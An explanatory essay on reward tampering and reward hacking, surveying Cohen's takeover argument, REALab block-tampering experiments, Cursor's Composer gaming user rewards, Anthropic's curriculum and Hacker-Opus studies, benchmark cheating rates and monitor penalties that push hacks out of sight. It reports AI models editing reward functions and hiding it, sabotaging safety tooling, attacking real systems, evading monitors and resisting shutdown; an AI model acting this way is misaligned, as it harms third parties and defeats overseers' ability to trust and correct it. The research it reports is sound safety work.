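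Cohen thinks rational planning of this kind is avoidable, because he has designed an agent that lacks it. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) compares two explanations of an agent's reward: the number someone types at a certain keyboard, and how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent, which weighs each explanation by its probability, would benefit from taking over the keyboard to see which is right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent values each plan by the worst prediction among the explanations it finds plausible. Taking over the keyboard wouldn't satisfy the operators, so the pessimistic agent gives that plan a low value and has no reason to try it. Cohen expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce the ordinary kind of agent unless designers make a special effort.

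The third premise is that the agent doesn't start with a large bias towards the box model. In AIXI, each extra bit in a model's program halves the model's initial weight. With the numbers above, the test is worthwhile only if the camera model is at most seven bits longer than the box model. For a chess program, the difference in length should be far larger. "Reward comes from winning" is a short explanation, but the alternative has to describe a planet with a computer on it that simulates a chess game and evaluates the result. A chess program would also struggle to run the experiment, since it can only choose among legal moves. An agent whose work already requires it to model cameras, computers and people needs to add very little to get the camera model.

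The argument probably depends most on this premise, and nobody can calculate whether it holds for a trained neural network, because such a network doesn't store its hypotheses as programs of measurable length. Cohen himself says it could hold for one agent and fail for another, depending on how people supply the reward and on the agent's environment.

### Securing the signal against people

Once the agent has adopted the camera model, it has a reason to make the camera read 1. It also has a reason to act against people if they can interfere. If they see a piece of paper taped over the lens, they will probably remove the paper and switch the agent off.

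Suppose the agent already gets the maximum reward of 1 per step, and people shut it down with probability q at each step. Its expected total reward is then about 1/q, which is about 1,000 if q is 1/1,000 and about a million if q is 1/1,000,000. Since the reward per step cannot go any higher, the agent can only gain more by lowering q. In Cohen's example, an agent that is already almost certain to keep its maximal reward for the next million years would still use resources to make this slightly more certain, for instance by building defences against comets, because its objective does not penalise the effort.

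Ring and Orseau reached a similar conclusion by letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. In the special case they analyse, the agent's program is either the original or a "simpleton" that always sets its own reward to 0. The original uses the delusion box to get a reward of 1 at every step, so it loses reward only if something replaces it. It can fake the reward without changing its other observations, so it can still watch for threats. Under these conditions, the optimal reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code.

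One of the interviewers on Hear This Idea objected that changing a memory cell would be much easier than taking over the world. Cohen agreed but said it wouldn't be enough, because people could still shut the computer down the next day. The other interviewer asked whether the argument needed the camera model at all, since an agent with the right objective might also want to prevent interference. Cohen accepted that an agent convinced of the box model might seek power too. But the number on the magic box measures how good the world is, so whatever raises it is good by definition. If the reward instead comes from a person who reports how satisfied they are, an agent that cares about the person's satisfaction, and not only about the report, has a reason not to take over, because the person would object.

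Cohen's fifth premise is that an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably gain this kind of control, unless a theoretical argument rules it out. The sixth is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable opponents in any winnable contest. He has in mind a contest over resources. According to University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent would use all the energy it could get to protect its reward, and people need some of that energy to grow food. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter write that deploying such an agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

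These two premises can be disputed even if the first four hold. Cohen thinks the fifth would fail for an agent sealed in a room with its operator if the agent cared only about rewards received before the door opened. Another proposal is to have other advanced agents stand guard. Cohen doubts this would work if the guards are also reward maximisers, because the first agent could offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse. An interviewer suggested removing this common interest by rewarding a guard for thwarting the first agent, but Cohen thinks the balance between them would be unstable because any advantage on one side could end it.

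The sixth premise restricts the conclusion to agents that would win against people trying to stop them. Cohen doubts that the argument applies to weaker agents, since an agent that people can still switch off would lose future reward by tampering where they can see it. If he is right, an agent that understands its situation will leave the camera alone while people can stop it, and its good behaviour then is weak evidence of what it would do later.

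## Why sandboxed tasks avoid the problem, and when they stop doing so

A program that learns Go by playing against itself picks a point on the board at each turn. When the game ends, separate code works out the result under fixed rules and returns, say, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. No sequence of legal moves changes those rules, so the program can affect its reward only through how the game goes. In the two-step diagram, the arrows from the states and actions into Θ₂ and Θ₃ disappear, and every remaining path from the first action to a reward runs through the states of the game. By Everitt and colleagues' criterion, the program can't have an instrumental goal to change its reward function, however well it plays.

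Go is a sandboxed task, meaning it takes place in a simulated or isolated environment intended to keep the agent's actions from reaching the reward process. Many of the best-known successes of reinforcement learning have been on sandboxed tasks. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) lists chess, backgammon, poker and StarCraft II among them. It also describes AlphaProof, a program that started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs mechanically.

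Such tasks are safe from tampering under three conditions:

- The agent's actions can't reach any part of the reward process.
- A formal rule computes the score, so nobody has to judge the result.
- The agent's outputs don't act on people during training.

A formal rule for computing reward isn't enough to avoid the problem if people are part of the task. When a system recommends posts and earns reward for clicks, a simple counter can compute the score, but the posts can still change the users who click.

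### Secure feedback

*REALab* defines "secure feedback" as the assumption that the reward an agent observes always matches the true reward. It distinguishes this from accurate feedback, the assumption that the reward the designers supply represents what they want. The boat that went in circles in Coast Runners received exactly the points its designers had assigned, so its feedback was secure but not accurate. A sandbox can therefore prevent tampering without preventing reward gaming.

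To drop the assumption of secure feedback, *REALab* replaces the ordinary Markov decision process with a corrupt-feedback one. At step t, the agent takes an action Aₜ in state Sₜ and also submits a query Kₜ, which is whatever it wants feedback about. Someone or something answers with the true feedback Dₜ₊₁. What the agent receives, however, is

observed feedback = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁),

where c is called the corruption function. In standard reinforcement learning, the query is simply the action just taken, the true feedback is the reward for it, and c returns D unchanged.

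The corruption depends on Sₜ₊₁, the state that the action led to, so an action can corrupt the feedback about itself. Suppose the assistant gives a useless answer, for which the true feedback is 0, and in the same step edits the ratings file so that every entry reads 1. In the new state, c turns a 0 into a 1, so training reinforces both the useless answer and the edit.

No learning method can cope with every possible c. If c returns a constant, for example, the feedback contains no information about the task. A designer who gives up secure feedback therefore has to make some other assumption about how the feedback can go wrong.

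The state also includes the user's frame of mind, so c can stand for a changed user as well as a changed file. In that case, *REALab* defines the true reward by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. This definition assumes that such preferences exist and that someone could find out what they are.

### A reward made of blocks

*REALab* is a simulated world of rooms, gates and apples in which the agent's reward is the distance between two movable blocks, the base and the offset. Suppose the base is at position 0 and the agent has earned a reward of 1. The program puts the offset block at position 1, and the agent reads 1 − 0 = 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to position 50, it reads 50 once, and the program corrects the block's position at the next reward. If the agent pushes the base block to −50 instead, the program still places the offset block relative to the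 base's original position, so every later reading is 50 too high.

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* describes an experiment on this platform with a task called Unlock Door. A large room contains small apples worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to another room with a large apple worth 10, and taking it ends the episode. The best plan is to collect the small apples before going through the door.

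The experimenters trained one agent on the reward it read from the blocks and another on the true reward, delivered through a channel it couldn't alter. They also trained agents on other kinds of feedback, and several of these agents tampered much less. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback written to the blocks and the feedback read from them ever differed by more than 10.

| How the agent received its reward | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
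|---|---|---|
| Read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

A return of 14.8 is roughly the reward for the large apple and five small ones. The agent that read the blocks ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. It did extremely well by the rewards it observed, with returns on a scale roughly 300 times larger than the other agent's.

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% presumably comes from bumping into them. That makes it a rough estimate of how much corruption happens by accident. The rate for the agent that read the blocks varied by about 20% between training runs, which is a lot, but far too little to account for the difference between the two agents.

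The 78% depends on the layout of the room, so it doesn't estimate how often agents would tamper elsewhere. In several experiments the researchers had to adjust the distance between the blocks and the apples, because when the blocks were too far away, the agent never explored enough to discover what moving them did. The result does show that an agent can learn to tamper through ordinary training, without any help, once tampering is within reach. Distance prevented tampering only because the agents could do the whole task without going near the blocks.

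### When actions reach the score

The first condition holds only if the software around the task works as its programmers intended. In Super Mario World, for example, an agent could use the right sequence of moves to trigger the code-execution flaw and control what is in the game's memory. It could then change the score that the training code reads from that memory, even if the training code sits outside the game.

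A beginner is unlikely to find this trick by chance. If it took 20 particular button presses in a row on a controller with eight buttons, random pressing would get them right about once in 8²⁰ attempts, or once in a billion billion. But *REALab* points out that the number of actions needed to tamper depends on how much a single action can do. An agent that issues instructions to a capable lower-level controller may need only one instruction to start such a sequence. An agent that has read a description of the flaw wouldn't need to explore to find it.

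In July 2026, OpenAI models left an evaluation sandbox to look for benchmark answers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models cheated on the tasks rather than altering a reward, but an agent that can leave a sandbox to find answers may also be able to reach a scoring program outside it.

Coding tasks can break the first condition without any flaw in the sandbox. A coding agent's sandbox is typically an isolated virtual computer that limits the agent's effects on the outside world. If the tests that determine the reward are stored on that computer, the isolation protects the outside world but not the reward process. The agent needs permission to edit files to do its job, and the same permission lets it replace a test with one that always passes.

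Designers can keep a clean copy of the tests elsewhere and run it after the agent has finished. This removes the easiest route to tampering, but the tests still have to run the agent's code, which can interfere with a test if both run in the same process. Designers would also have to isolate the agent's code from the tests, much as they would isolate a program from an untrusted source.

### When people supply the score

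Using human raters violates the other two conditions at once. Even if an assistant runs on a computer with no network connection and no access to its ratings, its answers still leave the computer, because a person has to read them to rate them. The path A₁ → S₂ → Θ₃ → R₃ runs through that person's mind, so better computer security can't remove it without also blocking the answers.

Accidental tampering also becomes more likely when the task involves interacting with the supervisor. *REALab* compares the policies that do a task well with those that corrupt the feedback. If a robot stacks boxes while a supervisor watches from another room, the two groups hardly overlap. If the task is to hold a conversation with the supervisor, almost anything the agent does affects the source of its feedback. For example, an assistant might reasonably magnify the screen of a user with poor eyesight. If this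 makes part of the satisfaction survey harder to notice, it also changes the feedback.

In offline training, an agent learns from a fixed set of data collected earlier and takes no actions while it learns, so it can't influence that data. But developers usually want to improve a system after releasing it, and over several rounds of offline training the agent's actions can affect its feedback. Suppose they train an assistant on last year's conversations, release it for a month, and then train the next version on that month's ratings. If the assistant made some users easier to please, their ratings are now in the data, and the second round reinforces whatever behaviour produced them. Everitt and colleagues analyse only agents that learn while they act, though they expect many of their results to carry over in some form to training in separate phases.

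Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, completes such a round in about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company releases a version of its coding model Composer, turns users' responses into rewards, and trains and tests a new version. Cursor had already trained Composer in simulated coding environments and says this worked very well. But it found users much harder to simulate than computers, and training on real users avoids the errors that a simulated user would introduce.

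Composer soon learned to exploit the new arrangement in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures never earned a negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The questions are reward gaming, but the invalid calls come closer to tampering because they kept evidence of failure out of training. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it computed the reward.

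Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real users will notice if their work isn't getting done. This argument is reasonable for crude cheating but less reassuring for the clarifying questions, which Cursor caught through its own monitoring. The argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want. In a comparison test, the share of users' follow-up messages that expressed dissatisfaction fell by about 3%, and the model's edits stayed in the code slightly more often. The model probably got better, but both measures would also improve if users became less inclined to check its work. A company that looked only at these measures couldn't tell which had happened.

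### Learning from the world

Keeping every agent in a sandbox would avoid these difficulties, but it would also rule out most of the work people want agents to do. For example, nobody has a formal rule for whether a patient feels better, and an agent can't teach someone Spanish without affecting that person.

Silver and Sutton want agents to work outside the sandbox. In their view, reinforcement learning did well on closed problems with precisely defined rewards but not on open-ended ones, and training on human data, which made up for this, has a drawback. If an expert judges an agent's proposals before anyone tries them, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happened. For a cake recipe, this means asking the person who ate the cake. Other examples are exam results, resting heart rate, profit and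 the carbon dioxide concentration in the air.

A single signal of this kind would make a poor objective for a general assistant, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that adapts to its user. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and output a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would correct the combination over time. They consider this adaptability a safety benefit. An agent rewarded for making paperclips, for example, could have its reward changed at the first signs of human concern, long before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, and that agents acting on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

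In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in this way but thinks the plan for controlling it would fail. An agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner, and one rewarded for its user's satisfaction could force the user to report being satisfied. Byrnes calls all of this specification gaming, but by Everitt and colleagues' definitions the paint shaker is input tampering and coercing the user is feedback tampering.

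Signals that don't depend on anyone's opinion have the same weakness if a complicated system produces them. *REALab* describes an imaginary AI that runs a trading firm whose assets are hard to value, and that subtly changes the program that calculates the firm's profit. The owners could catch this by selling everything and finding, for example, that assets recorded at $1 million raised only $10. But selling everything regularly is expensive, so the firm might lose a great deal before anyone checked.

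Byrnes argues that adapting the reward doesn't help if every reward function available to the system would lead to dangerous behaviour when a powerful agent maximised it. He calls this the plan's most central problem.

 

Silver and Sutton's proposal uses the user's satisfaction to correct the reward, which works only if the agent can't manipulate that satisfaction. The proposal therefore still relies on secure feedback, now from the user.

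Developers now train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, and change the reward. Byrnes thinks this approach, which Cursor's repairs illustrate, will keep working for some time. It stops working once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, because it is too late to change the reward if the agent has already escaped or rewritten its reward function. Rewarding only short-term results, such as fitness over the next hour, might reduce the danger, but it would also give up the long-range planning that Silver and Sutton hope for.

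The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether corrections will keep arriving in time, and repairs to present-day systems can't settle that. Byrnes's examples assume an agent that is far more capable than Composer and willing to coerce people for reward. Turner's objection that training needn't produce an agent that aims at reward casts some doubt on that willingness. But the objection is weaker here than elsewhere, because Turner limits it to methods that adjust a policy directly, while Silver and Sutton want agents that plan by using a model of the world to predict their future reward.

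### Does good behaviour carry over?

If a developer trains an agent in a sandbox and releases it once it behaves well, that good behaviour is little evidence of whether the agent will tamper with its reward, because it had no opportunity to do so in the sandbox. The observed and true rewards were equal at every step, so training equally reinforced policies that pursue the observed reward and policies that pursue the true one.

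Whether an agent tampers with a reward it can change depends largely on whether it is still learning. If a developer gave a finished Go network write access to its own score, it would presumably keep choosing Go moves, since no further reward would reinforce anything else. *REALab* makes an exception for a trained network that itself plans towards some goal. Such a network might have learned a goal that matched the true feedback throughout training, and its behaviour could change dramatically once the two no longer matched. An agent that keeps learning from a reward it can change is in the same position as the one that read its reward from the blocks. Its habits from the sandbox may delay its discovery of tampering, but tampering would still increase its reward.

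Agents may also behave differently when they can tell they are in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes tell when it is in a fake environment and then tries tricks that earn more reward there, though he gives no figures. This is the opposite of the usual worry, since the model cheats in the simulation and not in front of users. But if a model's behaviour depends on whether it detects a simulation, its good behaviour in one is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

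Sandboxes remain useful for finding designs that fail. *REALab* describes its platform as a "valid but incomplete" test for tampering. If an agent tampers with a few blocks in a simulated room, developers have good reason not to deploy its design where it could tamper with something that matters. But an agent that leaves the blocks alone might still tamper in the real world, where it would have many more ways to do so.

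## Tampering and cheating by trained language models

The agents in REALab had to come across the movable blocks by chance before they could learn to tamper with them. A language model may not need to discover tampering this way, because its training data includes a great deal of code and many descriptions of how developers train models. If it can open the file that computes its reward, it may be able to work out what an edit would do just by reading the file. In 2024, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether a model would make such an edit without being trained to do so.

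### From flattery to an edited reward function

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) describes how researchers trained a model on a "curriculum" of environments, each offering a chance to cheat more seriously than the last. In the first, the model earned reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. Finally, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own code, which it could edit to receive a much higher reward. They never trained it in this last environment, so any tampering there had to carry over from what it had learned earlier.

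Under Everitt and colleagues' definitions, the flattery is reward gaming because the model provides the agreement that the reward function scores highly. The altered checklist is closer to input tampering because it gives false information to whatever scores the work without changing the scoring rule. Editing the reward function is the clearest case of tampering.

The model edited its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and concealed the edit in seven of them. A model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful, without the curriculum, made no attempt to tamper in 100,000 trials. If that model's true rate had been 0.003%, the chance of seeing no attempts would have been about 5%. The curriculum therefore probably made tampering dozens of times more common, although it remained rare.

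The 45 trials are all those in which the model edited the reward function, whatever its reason. A model might rewrite the function because it thinks it has found a bug, so the number of deliberate attempts to get more reward could be lower. A bug fix is a less plausible explanation for the trials in which the model also hid the edit.

The researchers tried two ways of removing the behaviour. Adding training against a preference model, which scores answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, didn't significantly change the rate of tampering. Retraining the model to stop flattering users reduced tampering substantially, but the model still tampered significantly more often than one that had never been trained on the curriculum. A developer who corrects flattery may therefore not fully remove a more serious tendency that nobody has noticed.

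Anthropic acknowledges that the conditions were artificial. The researchers deliberately rewarded dishonesty, told the model it was in training, and gave it a hidden scratchpad where it could plan without oversight. They made no claim about how Anthropic's released models would behave in realistic situations.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review of 19 studies. They graded each study on whether it measures what it is meant to measure, whether it covers all of that property, and whether the result is likely to hold outside the experiment. Denison and colleagues' study got the middle grade, "proceed with caution", on all three. Based on that study and one other, the reviewers called reward hacking "weakly plausible" as a contributor to loss of control. They were judging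 the quality of the evidence, not estimating a probability. They think the main uncertainty is whether models would behave like this under natural conditions, since the experiments already show that they can.

The reviewers stopped searching for studies in August 2025. Anthropic has since run two experiments relevant to their question, both using environments from its real training runs rather than a specially built curriculum.

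### Cheating learned on real coding tasks

The first of these experiments appeared in November 2025. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the researchers gave hints about ways to cheat to a pretrained model, one trained only to predict text. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks, and it learned to cheat. Such cheats are gaming if they only satisfy weak tests and tampering if they interfere with the tests.

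Training that rewarded only cheating on code also led the model to misbehave in other ways. When asked to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. In another test, when someone asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that its real aim was to hack Anthropic's servers and that it should give a harmless-sounding answer instead. Neither act is reward tampering, because neither changed a score.

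The timing supports this explanation. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* quotes the researchers as saying that the other misconduct appeared "at the exact point" the model learned to cheat. If some other feature of the training were responsible, there would be no particular reason for the two to appear together. The experiment addresses the complaint about invented environments, but it can't show how often a model would discover the cheats for itself, because the model was given hints that a normal training run wouldn't provide.

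Further training on human feedback only partly corrected the misalignment. The model behaved well in ordinary conversation but remained misaligned in programming work, so a developer who tested it mainly by talking to it could have concluded that the problem was gone.

Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed, a method the researchers call inoculation prompting, worked better. The model could still learn to cheat, but it showed far less of the other misconduct. Strict warnings against cheating produced the highest levels of misalignment. The proposed explanation is that a model that cheats with permission has no reason to connect cheating with deception or sabotage. When a model cheats despite a warning, the reward reinforces disobedience as well as cheating.

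Permission to cheat doesn't correct the reward, though, and a model trained this way may go on cheating. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model with a permissive prompt, then removed the prompt after training. The model cheated less than one trained without the prompt, but it still cheated. According to The Decoder, Anthropic already uses inoculation when training its Claude models, as a backstop for cheating it fails to detect.

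How far cheating spreads seems to vary between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of coding problems whose automatic checkers have 26 kinds of flaw. Researchers trained models to exploit some of the flaws and tested them on others. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models exploited the new flaws more often after this training, whether or not the researchers asked them to cheat. Qwen models from Alibaba did so only when asked. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training models on examples of fairly harmless cheating also made them more likely to cheat in ways that required serious harm and evasion of oversight, though their awareness that they were being evaluated may have played a role.

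### A model trained on flawed environments

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were being evaluated without their usual cyber safeguards and reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. The UK AI Security Institute reported a similar incident in August, and OpenAI's models had left their own sandbox in July. The incidents raised the question of whether models had learned in training to get a result by any available means, though they weren't experiments on reward hacking.

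In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's large models, on 80 production environments that they knew were open to cheating. They consider this a plausible stand-in for a real training run at a company that had made little effort to prevent or detect reward hacking. They call the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

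The researchers then put Hacker-Opus in simulations based on the real incidents. In one, they told the model that it had access to the real internet and was not allowed to attack anything outside the evaluation. It attacked other organisations' systems even after describing them as real. In another, it stole credentials, spread through a cluster of computers, looked for the answer key on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and tried to hijack the grader. A third simulation included notes from an earlier agent that had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face and decided against it on ethical grounds. Hacker-Opus read the notes, confirmed that the site appeared to be real, and attacked it.

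Trying to hijack the grader is tampering, and in other tests the model was also willing to tamper with its own reward function. Stealing an answer key is better described as gaming, since the grader still works as written but receives correct answers that the model didn't work out. The theft would still do far more real-world harm than, for example, editing a test file on an isolated computer, so how dangerous an act is depends on more than whether it touches the reward process.

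Qi and colleagues' starting checkpoint, not yet trained on the flawed environments, never carried out an unauthorised attack in these simulations, so the training is a likely cause of Hacker-Opus's attacks. This is weaker evidence about the real incidents, because the researchers chose environments for their flaws, and an ordinary training run would mix such environments with many sound ones. The researchers call reward hacking in training only a plausible risk factor.

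The misconduct was also narrower than the 2025 results might have suggested. Hacker-Opus gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on a task. But it appeared aligned when an evaluation had no clear grader and offered no high reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no signs that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. The 2025 model did sabotage research, but the two experiments used different models and taught them to cheat in different ways, so comparing them doesn't show which difference explains the contrast.

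This makes a model like Hacker-Opus hard to detect. Qi and colleagues say that standard behavioural tests show little sign of a problem with it, and they expect auditors to need other methods, such as examining a model's internal workings.

### How often released models cheat

The AI safety company Gray Swan has published rates for released models on a benchmark of 25 scenarios in which an agent could score well without really completing its task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports these rates, among others:

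| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, so current training does not inevitably produce a high rate of cheating. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan still says developers should aim for a rate "very close to 0%", because agents meet such opportunities many times a day. An agent with an independent 0.8% chance of cheating at each of 100 opportunities has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once. If the chance at each opportunity is 4.1%, the chance of cheating at least once is over 98%.

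These rates cover all reward hacking and don't show how much of it was tampering. An agent that finds the answers somewhere or skips the work has gamed its score without touching the grader. Other benchmarks also mix gaming and tampering. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models a series of tasks with shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, inferring an answer from information stored near the task, or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work. The models took such shortcuts between 0% and 13.9% of the time. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) uses coding problems on which an agent can either write in the expected answers, which is gaming, or edit the test files, which is tampering. It checks for edited test files separately, and also uses hidden tests and a language model as a judge. The judge was very good at recognising clear cases, and the hidden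 tests added little.

The large gap between Thaman's highest rate and Gray Swan's probably reflects the choice of tasks as well as models. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, which tested Anthropic and OpenAI models in four scenarios, found that the results were also highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt. A single percentage is therefore a poor guide to how often a model will cheat in someone's daily work, though comparing models on the same scenarios is more informative.

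A model may also recognise that it is being tested. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, of knowing that it was being evaluated. Its 0.8% result could therefore partly reflect caution in situations that look like tests for cheating. Recognising a test could also increase cheating, as with Cursor's model, which tried more tricks when it could tell that its environment was fake. Without a measurement of cheating in ordinary use, it is hard to know which effect is larger.

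### Penalising what the model admits

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to find out whether a model is cheating. Google doesn't penalise what a model writes there, even to discourage thoughts of cheating. As an example of why, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

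Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the following figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of the model's reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

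These percentages are shares of the hacks, not of all tasks. Suppose the model began with 100 hacks in a given number of tasks, about 11 of them silent. If hacks increased in line with the signs of hacking, there would be 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. Someone who watched only the reasoning would see fewer signs of a problem, while the number of silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled.

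Google compared this with a similar run in which the process that assigned the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may differ in a larger run.

Ward and colleagues deliberately produced a similar result with an eight-billion-parameter model. The model had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, and it returned both a solution and a function for testing it. It earned full reward if its solution passed its own test. This let the researchers see it tamper in several ways, such as writing a test that accepts anything or leaving out one of the rules the test should enforce. Their monitor caught only the tests that accept anything.

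Without any penalty, the model learned to supply an empty test in most of its attempts. When the researchers penalised whatever the monitor flagged, the model stopped doing this completely. Instead, it dropped a rule from the test in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before this training. The monitor did not flag these attempts, so a developer relying on it would have thought the model never cheated. Larger and smaller penalties had much the same result.

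In both cases, the penalty depended on detection, so the model could avoid it by cheating undetected as well as by not cheating. Ward and colleagues had more success when they used the monitor to decide which parts of the network each example could change, instead of including it in the reward. Flagged examples changed only a set of added parameters, which the researchers deleted after training. Cheating then fell to nearly zero, including the kinds that the monitor couldn't recognise. Their reinforcement-learning experiments used small models and simple tasks, and it isn't yet clear how well the method would work in a large training run.

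### Reward, habit or the grader?

Cohen expects an advanced agent to look for whatever produces its reward and try to control it, while Turner expects training to strengthen the habits that happened to earn reward. The experiments with language models suggest another possibility, that a model works out what a visible grader will accept and supplies it. The three make different predictions:

| What the model pursues | If there is no grader in sight | If it comes to believe that the grader wants something else |
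|---|---|---|
| Reward itself | It looks for ways to get reward later | It does what the grader now wants |
| Habits that earned reward | It keeps the same habits | It carries on as before |
| Whatever a visible grader will accept | It behaves as its other training taught it | It does what the grader now wants |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether models act on their beliefs about what their grader wants. The researchers changed what a model believed about the preferences of its grader and of other authorities, such as its developers, and measured how far its behaviour shifted towards the grader's preferences. The average shift in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, was 33 percentage points, and it rose to 86 points after training that rewarded cheating on tests. A model with only fixed habits wouldn't respond this way to a new belief about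 its grader.

Ordinary training can have a similar effect. The same researchers examined OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a training run that aimed only to improve capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly chose to satisfy the grader when other authorities wanted something else, while its behaviour in comparisons without a grader changed relatively little. In some cases it did what it believed the grader would reward even though it acknowledged in its reasoning that its developers wanted something else. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that, during capabilities training, came to give more weight to hints about reward than to direct instructions.

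Turner's account can explain much of this if habits can be very general. A model that trains on many tasks with different graders will earn reward whenever it finds out what the current grader rewards, so training should also strengthen the habit of finding this out. Cohen's example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another has the same structure. He seems to have been right that varied tasks encourage a model to look for evidence of what earns reward, but that doesn't mean the model will care about reward when it isn't doing a task.

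Hacker-Opus is the best evidence on the table's middle column, and it fits the third row. It did serious harm to score well but appeared aligned when there was no clear grader. Cohen's argument that an agent would protect its reward from people depends on the agent valuing reward over many future steps. An agent that seeks reward only within the current task has much less to gain from preventing a later shutdown, which would explain why Qi and colleagues found no self-preservation.

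That finding is reassuring only to the extent that their tests could have detected the alternative. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. It notes that a model might value the grader's approval for its own sake or seek it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. Both kinds of model would try to satisfy a visible grader. A model protecting another goal might also behave well when it saw no grader, if it suspected someone was watching.

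None of these results meets the condition Turner set for conceding. Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8% is not far below his threshold of 70%, but it includes cheating that doesn't change the reward signal. Hacker-Opus was willing to tamper with its reward function, but only after its developers had trained it on tasks chosen because they rewarded cheating.

A tendency to satisfy visible graders would still matter a great deal in practice, because much useful work comes with a visible grader. Programmers give coding agents tests to pass, and companies give agents targets to meet. Users who rate an assistant's answers are also graders, and some models have learned to manipulate them.

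## Designs that remove the reason to tamper with a stored reward

An ordinary reward-maximising agent can gain by rewriting its reward parameters Θ because the new parameters determine its later rewards. Current-reward-function optimisation removes this gain by having the agent, at each step k, use its current reward function to score all the states it predicts a plan would lead to. The agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ) over the later steps t, whereas an ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ). A future rewrite changes Θₜ but not Θₖ, so it adds nothing to the plan's score.

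Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into the problem, while designing agents that can rewrite any part of their own code, including the reward function. He proposed this solution in 2007, and Daniel Dewey also discussed it in 2011.

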